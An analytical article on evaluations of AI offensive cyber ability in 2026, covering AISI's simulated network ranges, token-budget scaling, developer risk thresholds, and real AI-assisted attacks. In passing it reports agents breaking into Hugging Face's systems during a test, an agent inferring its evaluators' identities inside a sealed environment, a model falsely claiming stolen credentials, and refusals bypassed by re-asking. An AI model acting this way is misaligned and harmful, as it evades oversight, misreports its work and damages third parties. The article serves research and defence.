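| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 runs | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, the early version of Mythos Preview got at least as far on average as any of the seven earlier models did in its best run. On Cooling Tower, the newest of those seven were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third.

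Both ranges have a planned route. AISI describes its ranges of this period as a sequence of flaws leading from the starting point to the goal. A model has to find each flaw and work out how to use it, but the designers made sure there is always a next one to find.

### What a larger budget adds

Progress along the route depends heavily on how much computing a model may use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that the number of steps rises with the logarithm of the token budget:

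average steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of steps, *b*. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, its average rose from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, so *b* was about 5.8.

By comparison, 18 months of new models, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, added 8.1 steps at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. Raising the budget tenfold therefore added about as many steps as 13 months of new models. It also required no technical skill from the person running the model, only money for more tokens.

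In the study, performance did not plateau as the token budget grew. Opus 4.6's average run fell 16.4 steps short of finishing The Last Ones. If the trend continued, closing that gap would take almost three more tenfold increases in tokens, to about 70 billion a run. At roughly $2.30 per million tokens, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, that would cost about $155,000, which a government or a successful criminal gang could afford.

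But the line probably doesn't continue that far. The study stopped at 100 million tokens, and nearly all of the extra steps would be among the slowest. If one of them required something Opus 4.6 couldn't do, the line would flatten there. The Decoder describes an AISI chart on which GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves are still climbing steeply past a million tokens. So a full attack was almost certainly out of reach for GPT-4o at any realistic price. Nobody has tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete one with more than 100 million tokens.

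A large token budget is also useful only if the scaffold can handle it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that the long runs relied on context compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a run so that the model can continue past the limit of what it can read at once. A 2024 model might get more from 100 million tokens with a good compaction system than it did with the tools of its time.

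### Zero Energy

Mythos Preview had finished both ranges by May 2026, so AISI needed harder ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. SpecterOps had also built the ranges for the study of seven models, according to an AISI statement in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

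Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three separately administered parts, for office work, management and research. Administrators must use a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The attacker starts with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and in this network an attacker could reuse it as a credential.

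AISI gave the models this goal with no hints and no internet access. It wanted to see whether they could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Without a planned route there is no list of steps to count, so a run either produces the right hash or fails.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
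|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, using a version from shortly before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

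These results are much more decisive than the ones on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete all twelve runs only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is probably higher than that. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is also very unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures in the fifteen runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if the two models are equally good.

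So this is the first success among OpenAI's models, but it may not be the first among all models, because AISI has not yet reported results on Zero Energy for other companies' models. Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, might have solved Zero Energy before either Astra model existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the tests show the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but Mythos Preview's published results are from easier ranges.

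### AISI's expectation

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber ability all year, but progress still exceeded them.

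AISI's surprise deserves more weight than a wrong forecast by outsiders, who may not know the test well, because AISI designed this test and had measured cyber ability for three years. But Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than AISI's estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months. Anyone who judged the range's difficulty by the models available when work began would have been a full doubling out of date by the time the range was ready.

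The models also faced an easier network than the one in the forecast, because of a mistake in how AISI had set it up.

### An easier start, and nobody responding

The mistake was in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Zero Energy therefore measured how far an attacker could get once inside the network, not whether the models could get in from outside.

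The mistake also weakens the idea that the models found a way through a network experts had thought secure. Diario TI, citing a newsletter, says the NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. But that design did not include the faulty router. The comparison between models still holds, because AISI had not yet corrected the fault when GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

AISI had turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates sensitive data from the rest of the system, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. This also disabled Credential Guard, which protects stored login credentials. Because the goal of the test was to obtain a credential, this could have mattered a good deal, although the models might have had another way to reach the hash. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have been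 able to use flaws that a company with up-to-date systems would already have fixed.

The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company. Its size makes the test too easy, since a larger network takes longer to search, but forgotten systems and careless users would give an attacker more ways in, so leaving them out makes it too hard. Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

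The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", even though AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. A better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a human hacker could raise performance. The description is reasonable for the models' ability on this network, but it doesn't follow that 100% is a floor for real networks, where somebody may be monitoring for attacks.

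Zero Energy's protective software could block things automatically, but no people or AI systems investigated alerts, cut off machines or changed passwords during the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run, so a security team would have had most of a day to notice it. The team would have had almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, so the time available to defenders fell by nearly two thirds between the two releases.

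Reports from 2025 and early 2026 that AI agents failed against defended targets are therefore only partly out of date. Zero Energy shows that the best models can now defeat a hardened configuration with some automatic protection. It provides no evidence about human defenders, who may have been the main obstacle in some of those earlier failures. AgentCyberRange, a June 2026 test with a reported result of 28% on web tasks, also predates both Astra models. That result is an average over separate tasks, so it can't be compared directly with repeated success on one network.

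Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network with Credential Guard off and older patches might not have counted as fully hardened in Irregular's tests, which also use different kinds of target.

Irregular's separate tests of evasion, or avoiding detection, are a better guide to what defenders would face. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so stealth was probably not what made the difference on Zero Energy. An alert security team might stop Astra about as often as Sol at the same stage, though Astra would reach more of the later stages.

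RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need active defenders, because models may soon saturate ranges without them. It also reports that one model used progress a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. A defender who doesn't fully clean up after an attack could therefore make the next one cheaper. Testers must also restore a range completely between runs, or they will credit one model with another's work.

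The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written by Peter Haigh. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh cautioned that the test does not show that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

### What the Astra models did differently

Apart from the success rate, AISI reports that when hardened services resisted attack, the models formed hypotheses about how those services behaved and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they had learned from different systems, and built tools or repaired ones that didn't work. This drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. According to Help Net Security, AISI says none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

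RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI also says this ability to adapt played a notable part in the models' success. This is the right kind of evidence, though it is weaker than saying the models would have failed without that ability.

However, much of the activity on AISI's list predates the Astra models. Any model that debugs an exploit has to guess why the last version failed, change something and run it again. Opus 4.6 wrote and ran tests for suspected bugs in Firefox, though Mozilla's scaffold was designed to make it do this. Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine by a route that two specialists had dismissed as too complicated.

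Earlier systems had also pieced together information that nobody meant to give them. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. It had to infer these from scattered clues, though it did not attack a hardened service.

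Another model had found an attack route that nobody had planted before the Astra models did. In a July 2026 case study, AISI used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. Using less than £150 worth of tokens, one of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by chaining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compared the skills involved to those its ranges test. Finding such mistakes may have required less experimenting than Zero Energy did, but the Astra result can't be new just because nobody had planted a route.

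Earlier models could already form hypotheses and build tools, so those abilities don't distinguish the new method. Security specialists had a more useful distinction long before language models, between penetration testing and security research. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their networks, mostly apply known techniques with existing tools, while security researchers work out new techniques when the known ones fail. In these terms, the claim is that the Astra models switched from penetration testing to security research during an attack, without a person or a scaffold telling them to.

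AISI's account supports this more interesting claim, but Mythos Preview's V8 exploit looks like research too. To exclude that exploit, we would have to require that the research take place across several machines in a network. The description would then fit Zero Energy so closely that it would be hard to tell whether it describes a new method or just a new place to use one.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity has a similar ambiguity. It involves developing and carrying out new attack strategies against protected targets without help. Anews reports that AISI's researchers thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at that level. But an attack strategy can be new to defenders even if the model finds it by the same trial and error that earlier models used. The threshold is mainly about what a model can achieve, so meeting it is stronger evidence that the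 consequences have changed than that the model uses a new method.

### Whether earlier ranges called for research

The main alternative to the method being new is that earlier models could have done the same kind of research but had no reason to. AISI describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had laid out the flaws in order. A model that can reach the next machine with a known technique would waste tokens by inventing another.

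AISI could check this by running the Astra models on The Last Ones. If they finish it without doing any research, the lack of research in older models' runs there is no evidence of what those models could do. If the Astra models do research even on this easy range, where older ones never did, the case for a new method becomes much stronger.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more useful evidence, because Sol attacked a network that did require research. Sol may never have tried to investigate the services that resisted its attacks, which would suggest that the Astra models did something new. Or it may have formed hypotheses and run experiments, but chosen bad ones, misread the results or given up too soon. In that case the Astra models are better at something Sol already did, and the difference is one of degree.

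Irregular's narrow challenges give some support to the second possibility. Sol succeeded 94% of the time on simulated network attacks and 85% of the time on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Small differences at each step multiply over a long attack, so Sol could be nearly as good at the individual skills and still fail every run on Zero Energy. But both models scored close to the maximum, so these results would not reveal any larger gap on harder challenges. The challenges may also have been too short to require research.

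The evidence so far is stronger for a first success on a hardened network than for a new method. AISI has seen the Astra models' transcripts and regards the behaviour as unprecedented on its ranges, which is a good reason to take the claim seriously. But its comparison is across ranges of very different difficulty, and clearly similar behaviour had appeared earlier in exploit writing.

### Records that could settle the question

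The transcripts of Sol's failed runs would be the best place to start. Before reading them, AISI could write down what counts as research. It could require, for example, that the model encounter a service that known techniques don't defeat, run a test that could prove its guess wrong, and change its plan because of the result. Specialists would then mark excerpts from Sol's and Astra's runs without knowing which model produced them or whether the run succeeded. Otherwise they might call the same behavior an experiment in a successful run and flailing in a failed one.

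The commands a model runs are more reliable evidence than its explanations, because it can run a useful experiment without stating a hypothesis, or state one and then ignore the result. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Records of other models may exist too. In an exercise later covered by an incident report, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on an existing range and a new one. If the new range was hard enough to require research, the transcripts could show how often each model attempted that research. A steady rise over successive models, say from 5% of runs to 20% to 60%, would suggest a gain of degree, while a sudden jump from zero with one model would suggest a new method, at least among those models.

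Even 122 runs are too few to show that the older models never did research. Spread evenly, they come to about nine for each model on each range. If a model did research in one run out of ten, there would be about a 39% chance of not seeing it in nine runs.

AISI could find out whether the research was necessary by changing the test conditions, but not by reading transcripts. It could let GPT-6.2 Astra use ready-made tools on Zero Energy and stop it from writing its own. If Astra still succeeded almost every time, it hadn't needed to build its own tools. AISI could also give Sol a short hint about an idea that Astra had discovered by experiment. If Sol then finished the attack, it had lacked that idea. If it still failed, the problem was probably persistence or precision.

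The next version of Zero Energy will make some of these comparisons easier. Mathur reports that AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network better and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The older models could attempt both, and even at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 a run, a hundred runs would cost about $43,000.

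## What changes for attackers and defenders

A gradual gain in ability can have a sudden effect if it carries attackers past some threshold outside the test. Suppose that breaking into a small company takes $10,000 worth of an expert's time, and that a criminal could sell the stolen data for $5,000. Hackers motivated by money have no reason to attack. If the cost of the attack falls by a tenth every month, the company is safe for six months and becomes a target in the seventh. This can happen even if the models improve no faster that month than before, because the threshold is set by the value of the data.

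To show that AI has changed the consequences, we need to identify such a limit and show that attackers have passed it.

### The lines developers draw

AI companies specify in advance which abilities will make them apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* paraphrases High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either produce, "without human intervention", working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only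 a high-level goal.

High already includes zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical requires more systems, less human help or more originality, all of which come in degrees. A fairly arbitrary cutoff can still work if people can measure against it, as drivers can with a speed limit, but nobody has a way to measure "many", "hardened" or "novel".

"Many" could refer to products or to installed copies. A flaw in one popular browser puts a huge number of computers at risk but affects only one product. If "many" refers to products, a few successes are weak evidence. A model that could defeat only 22% of hardened products would still defeat both of two randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty.

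"Hardened" could mean that certain defences are switched on, or that a skilled human team has tried to break in for a month and failed. The first definition is easier to check, but it goes out of date as attackers learn to get past those defences.

Whether an attack is "novel" depends on how finely we describe it, as with new methods, and on whom it has to be new to. One workable test would be whether the detection rules defenders had before the attack would have missed it. If so, defenders have to do something new, which is why novelty matters.

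The phrase "without human intervention" is also now used more loosely. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it explained that the model could work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a hint every few hours would fit that description but not the original phrase.

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, so it didn't design the levels to fit Astra, but it had to interpret their wording after seeing Astra's results. Its standard of proof has also varied. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it said Astra was Critical. These dates show when OpenAI became confident enough to act, which may be some time after the ability appeared.

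According to Irregular's account from early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses criteria similar to OpenAI's. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses how far attackers could use a model to carry out operations with severe consequences. This is closer to the idea of changed consequences than OpenAI's Critical level, which is about what the model can do by itself. A model that made skilled criminals ten times as productive but still needed their help might reach DeepMind's level without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

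Irregular thinks developers should worry about models that can do the few steps of an attack that used to require a specialist. If a model can do those steps, a criminal of ordinary skill can do the rest. Irregular argues that tests of whether a model can complete a whole attack alone hide progress on those steps.

### Two verdicts on Astra

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical partly because of expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined exploits into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it used several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test Astra, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened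 targets".

The two organisations tested different things. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to execute code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need another exploit to take over an ordinary computer. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra's attack also escaped the browser sandbox. OpenAI's published examples cover a few targets in depth, whereas Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware.

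Both results can be right, since Astra can defeat some hardened products, as OpenAI reports, and still fail against the ones Irregular chose. They conflict only over whether Astra can defeat "many" such products, which Irregular's results give reason to doubt. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite.

Those labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, though. They are Irregular's predictions, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A better test of "many" would be to pick perhaps thirty hardened products in advance, leave all their defences on, and count how many Astra can defeat without help.

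Irregular still concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The model found zero-days, including one in the latest version of a widely used open-source database. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over a network could use the flaw to run commands on it. Attackers can choose easy targets, so a flaw like this could do more damage than an exploit for the best-defended browser. OpenAI uses the Critical rating to decide which safeguards to apply, but the rating is a poor measure of how many companies are at risk.

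### Who can attack

In April 2026, the British minister Liz Kendall wrote to business leaders that the most serious cyberattacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). Two RAND studies test her claim most directly.

In the first study, the best chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference to how well people did on capture-the-flag challenges. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and even among participants with some security background. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, but the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

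The second study used newer models, and its agent could run commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. RAND's results don't separate the effects of these two changes. No novices took part in the second study, so RAND is inferring that they could do the same. The inference seems sound for these challenges, because the people running the agent had little to do except deal with programs that had stopped responding. But a real attacker also has to choose a victim, avoid getting caught and turn stolen data into money.

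More people can now attack, and each attacker can examine more targets. Irregular argues that most companies have relied on attackers being scarce. A software company with 50 employees may never have faced an expert attacker because the experts had richer targets. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems similarly argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that cheap agents can search the forgotten websites and old interfaces that a skilled human wouldn't spend time on.

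Suppose a company has 100 systems connected to the internet, and each independently has a 1% chance of having a usable weakness. A human attacker who has time to examine five of them has a 5% chance of finding a way in. An AI agent that examines all 100 has a 63% chance, even if it is no better than the human at examining any one system.

Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, calls this kind of change a widening gap between skill and ability. Before AI, people with little skill could already attack computers using tools that others had written, and AI lets them do much more. Schneier also worries that people who gain the ability without the training won't learn restraint. Doctors know how to poison people, but he thinks their long training teaches them not to. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because many people have learned to hack outside any profession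 and used the skill for crime.

Companies can refuse to help attackers, but only with models they control. Schneier expects such restrictions to delay attackers by a few months at best. AISI's measurements roughly support that figure. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was about seven months on cyber ranges, though AISI gives that result less weight because it has few ranges. Schneier also says that small open models are already as good as the leading ones, but AISI's results don't support this.

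If open models lag Astra's September 2026 release by four to seven months, comparable ones would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects them sometime in 2027. But AISI measured that lag before Astra existed, and said it was unclear whether open models would match even the unusually large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 failed to write a complete V8 exploit in July, but Mythos Preview was only three months old then, so the failure doesn't show whether open models will match those gains.

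Price may matter as much as the lag. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these, but an attacker can run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Unless failed attempts have other drawbacks, Opus is the better buy only if each run is more than 71 times as likely to succeed. AISI could get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again.

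### What attackers could already do

Some security specialists think the alarm about new models overlooks how successful attackers already were. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank, argues that the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and a few others have probably had abilities like Mythos Preview's for years, at a higher price. He says the most advanced criminals already succeed often enough that better tools would mainly save them money. He thinks countries and gangs that lack specialists will gain the most, and that the likely result is more crime but not an existential threat.

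Outsiders can't check what intelligence agencies could do in secret. But even if Lewis is right, his argument counts against only some of the claims about AI. It suggests that some human organisation could already do nearly everything models have achieved. It also implies that more people are becoming able to do it, which can change the consequences.

Justin Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, objects to the focus on zero-days. He writes that most organisations lose to attackers who buy a stolen password, trick an employee or use a known flaw that nobody fixed. The NCSC's figures fit this. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, none of which requires a zero-day: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid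 account, or an attack on a remote-access service.

If a company's passwords are for sale, the scarcity of good exploit writers does little to protect it. Elze's point is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses ExploitBench scores to estimate the danger to ordinary companies.

Elze still thinks Mythos Preview matters, however. Attackers never use most known software flaws, partly because it takes work to find out which ones are reachable and to write exploits for them. He thinks defenders have depended on that inefficiency more than they admit. If AI does the work, companies have less time to install a patch before someone attacks. Attackers who got in with a stolen password may also gain higher privileges sooner.

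### Attacks outside the laboratory

Mathur reports that AISI lists several obstacles between a test result and a real attack. The attacker has to get around the model's safeguards, find a way into the network, and either evade the security team or act before it can respond. Evidence that attackers have overcome these obstacles has to come from actual incidents.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. It also said Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. These are the company's own estimates, and the percentage depends on how one counts the work. The campaign is good evidence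 that AI can take over much of the labour of hacking, but it doesn't show that the group needed AI to succeed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the ExploitGym test. No human attacker had chosen the victim. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents did this, so there is less doubt about AI's role than in most criminal cases.

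Criminal and state use of ARTEX seems to have grown quickly after its release in July 2026. ARTEX is an open-source framework that lets several AI agents run hacking tools and adapt to the results. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. Its developer withdrew it in October and said it was meant only for authorised testing, but copies still circulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI has found attackers using it around the world since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

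Reports differ considerably on the scale of these attacks. In October, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this gave them access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* refers only to attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* also describes attempts, and says the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised accounts, which would be about 7% of the 2,250.

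Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica reports that the group attacked over 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. The figures may count different things, but the first report implies a success rate of about 5% and the second could imply 70%.

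There is better agreement about which models attackers use. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, because they were cheap, reasonably capable and helped with anything described as penetration testing. Amazon found one group that paid for its AI models with stolen access keys, so even an expensive model could cost it almost nothing. The group's models then searched for more keys.

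So most of these attackers weren't using the best models available. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, says that frameworks like ARTEX let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC agrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the frameworks mostly look for default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak interfaces between programs.

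The evidence that novices are behind these attacks is weaker. The FBI says ARTEX allows people with minimal expertise to run complex operations, but several of the known users are state-linked groups that were already highly skilled. A South Korean gang may be an exception. According to iAfrica, police there arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of the attacks used ARTEX, but we can't infer how skilled the suspects were from the number arrested.

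In other cases, the role of AI is uncertain or limited. An attack in late November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reports that the department had no evidence of stolen personal data and gave no details about the source. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government hasn't identified the tools and that his statement isn't a forensic finding. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes an AI-driven ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, that began with a system missing an available patch.

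The NCSC's annual review says that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The review covers the year to the end of August 2026, before Astra's release and the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September. The NCSC's later guidance also found no new weaknesses, so the conclusion still held in November.

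But investigators are more likely to notice some attacks than others. ARTEX generates a lot of traffic, and researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. Someone who used a stronger model to find one zero-day, and exploited it quietly, might not appear in any figures. From these incidents, we know that AI has made familiar attacks faster and more common, but we can infer much less about whether anyone is using the abilities that Astra showed in tests.

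### Patching in hours

When AISI announced in December 2026 that the Astra models had solved Zero Energy, Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security the NCSC usually finds there.

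Haigh told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He also advised them to monitor for intrusions continuously, retire systems that nobody can patch, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of this advice is new but said it is now more urgent.

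A simple model shows why hours might matter. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, the time until someone attacks a particular company with it is random, with an average of *T* days and a constant chance of attack each day. If the company takes *d* days to install the patch, the chance that the attack comes first is

1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

The table compares illustrative averages of 30 days and three days to show what happens if AI makes attackers ten times as fast.

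| Time to install the patch | Attack comes first (*T* = 30 days) | Attack comes first (*T* = 3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | Over 99% |
| 3 days | 10% | 63% |
| 7 hours | 1% | 9% |

A company's risk depends only on how fast it patches relative to how fast attackers work, so defenders can offset a tenfold gain in attackers' speed by patching ten times as fast. A company that used to patch in three days would now have to patch in about seven hours to keep its risk at the old level. NCSC New Zealand warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

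But patches offset only part of the danger. They don't fix leaked passwords or badly configured systems, which are what ARTEX and similar frameworks mostly look for. They also can't stop an attack through a zero-day, and they come too late if the attacker is already inside. According to MeriTalk, the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If a third of a company's break-ins started with flaws that already had patches, perfect patching would prevent at most a third, and fewer if the attackers then tried another route.

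Patching quickly carries its own risks, because an untested patch can break a system the business depends on. Roth similarly points out that during an attack, the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour, even when the alert arrives in seconds.

Reducing exposure helps against more kinds of attack. In the earlier example, an agent had a 63% chance of finding a weakness in at least one of 100 systems. If the company takes 80 of them off the internet, the chance falls to 18%, whether the weaknesses are old flaws, zero-days or bad passwords. Defenders could also run the same kind of agent first. If it finds and fixes nine weaknesses in ten, the chance falls to 10% with all 100 systems still connected, or 2% with only 20. This assumes that the attacker's agent is no better at finding the rest, which may stop being true when a stronger model comes out.

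Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own code and settings, and approved organisations get access to the strongest models before open versions exist. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends using AI to harden systems, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response. Britain has started using AI to harden its own software. A pilot that used AI to search government code found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Attackers' agents also currently trade stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch. The NCSC suggests planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would look, so that an agent that tries them wastes time and sets off an alarm.

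Attackers can automate more freely than defenders. An attacker's agent can break things with little consequence to the attacker, whereas a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server harms the organisation it is meant to protect. Dave Chismon of the NCSC says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that automated defence might therefore struggle to keep up with automated attack. He advises organisations to automate the least risky actions first, such as giving advice to a person, and not to wait for AI to protect them. Irregular adds that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything.

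In the long run, defenders may do better by removing opportunities for attack than by racing to stop each attack. Elze gives the example of American retailers, where criminals used to break into payment systems and copy card details from memory. Chip cards and stronger encryption made the stolen data much less useful, so this kind of theft became less profitable. Software that rules out whole classes of flaw could do the same to some AI-assisted attacks. But replacing old software takes years, and going by the lag AISI measured, defenders have only four to seven months before open models catch up with the ones they can use today.
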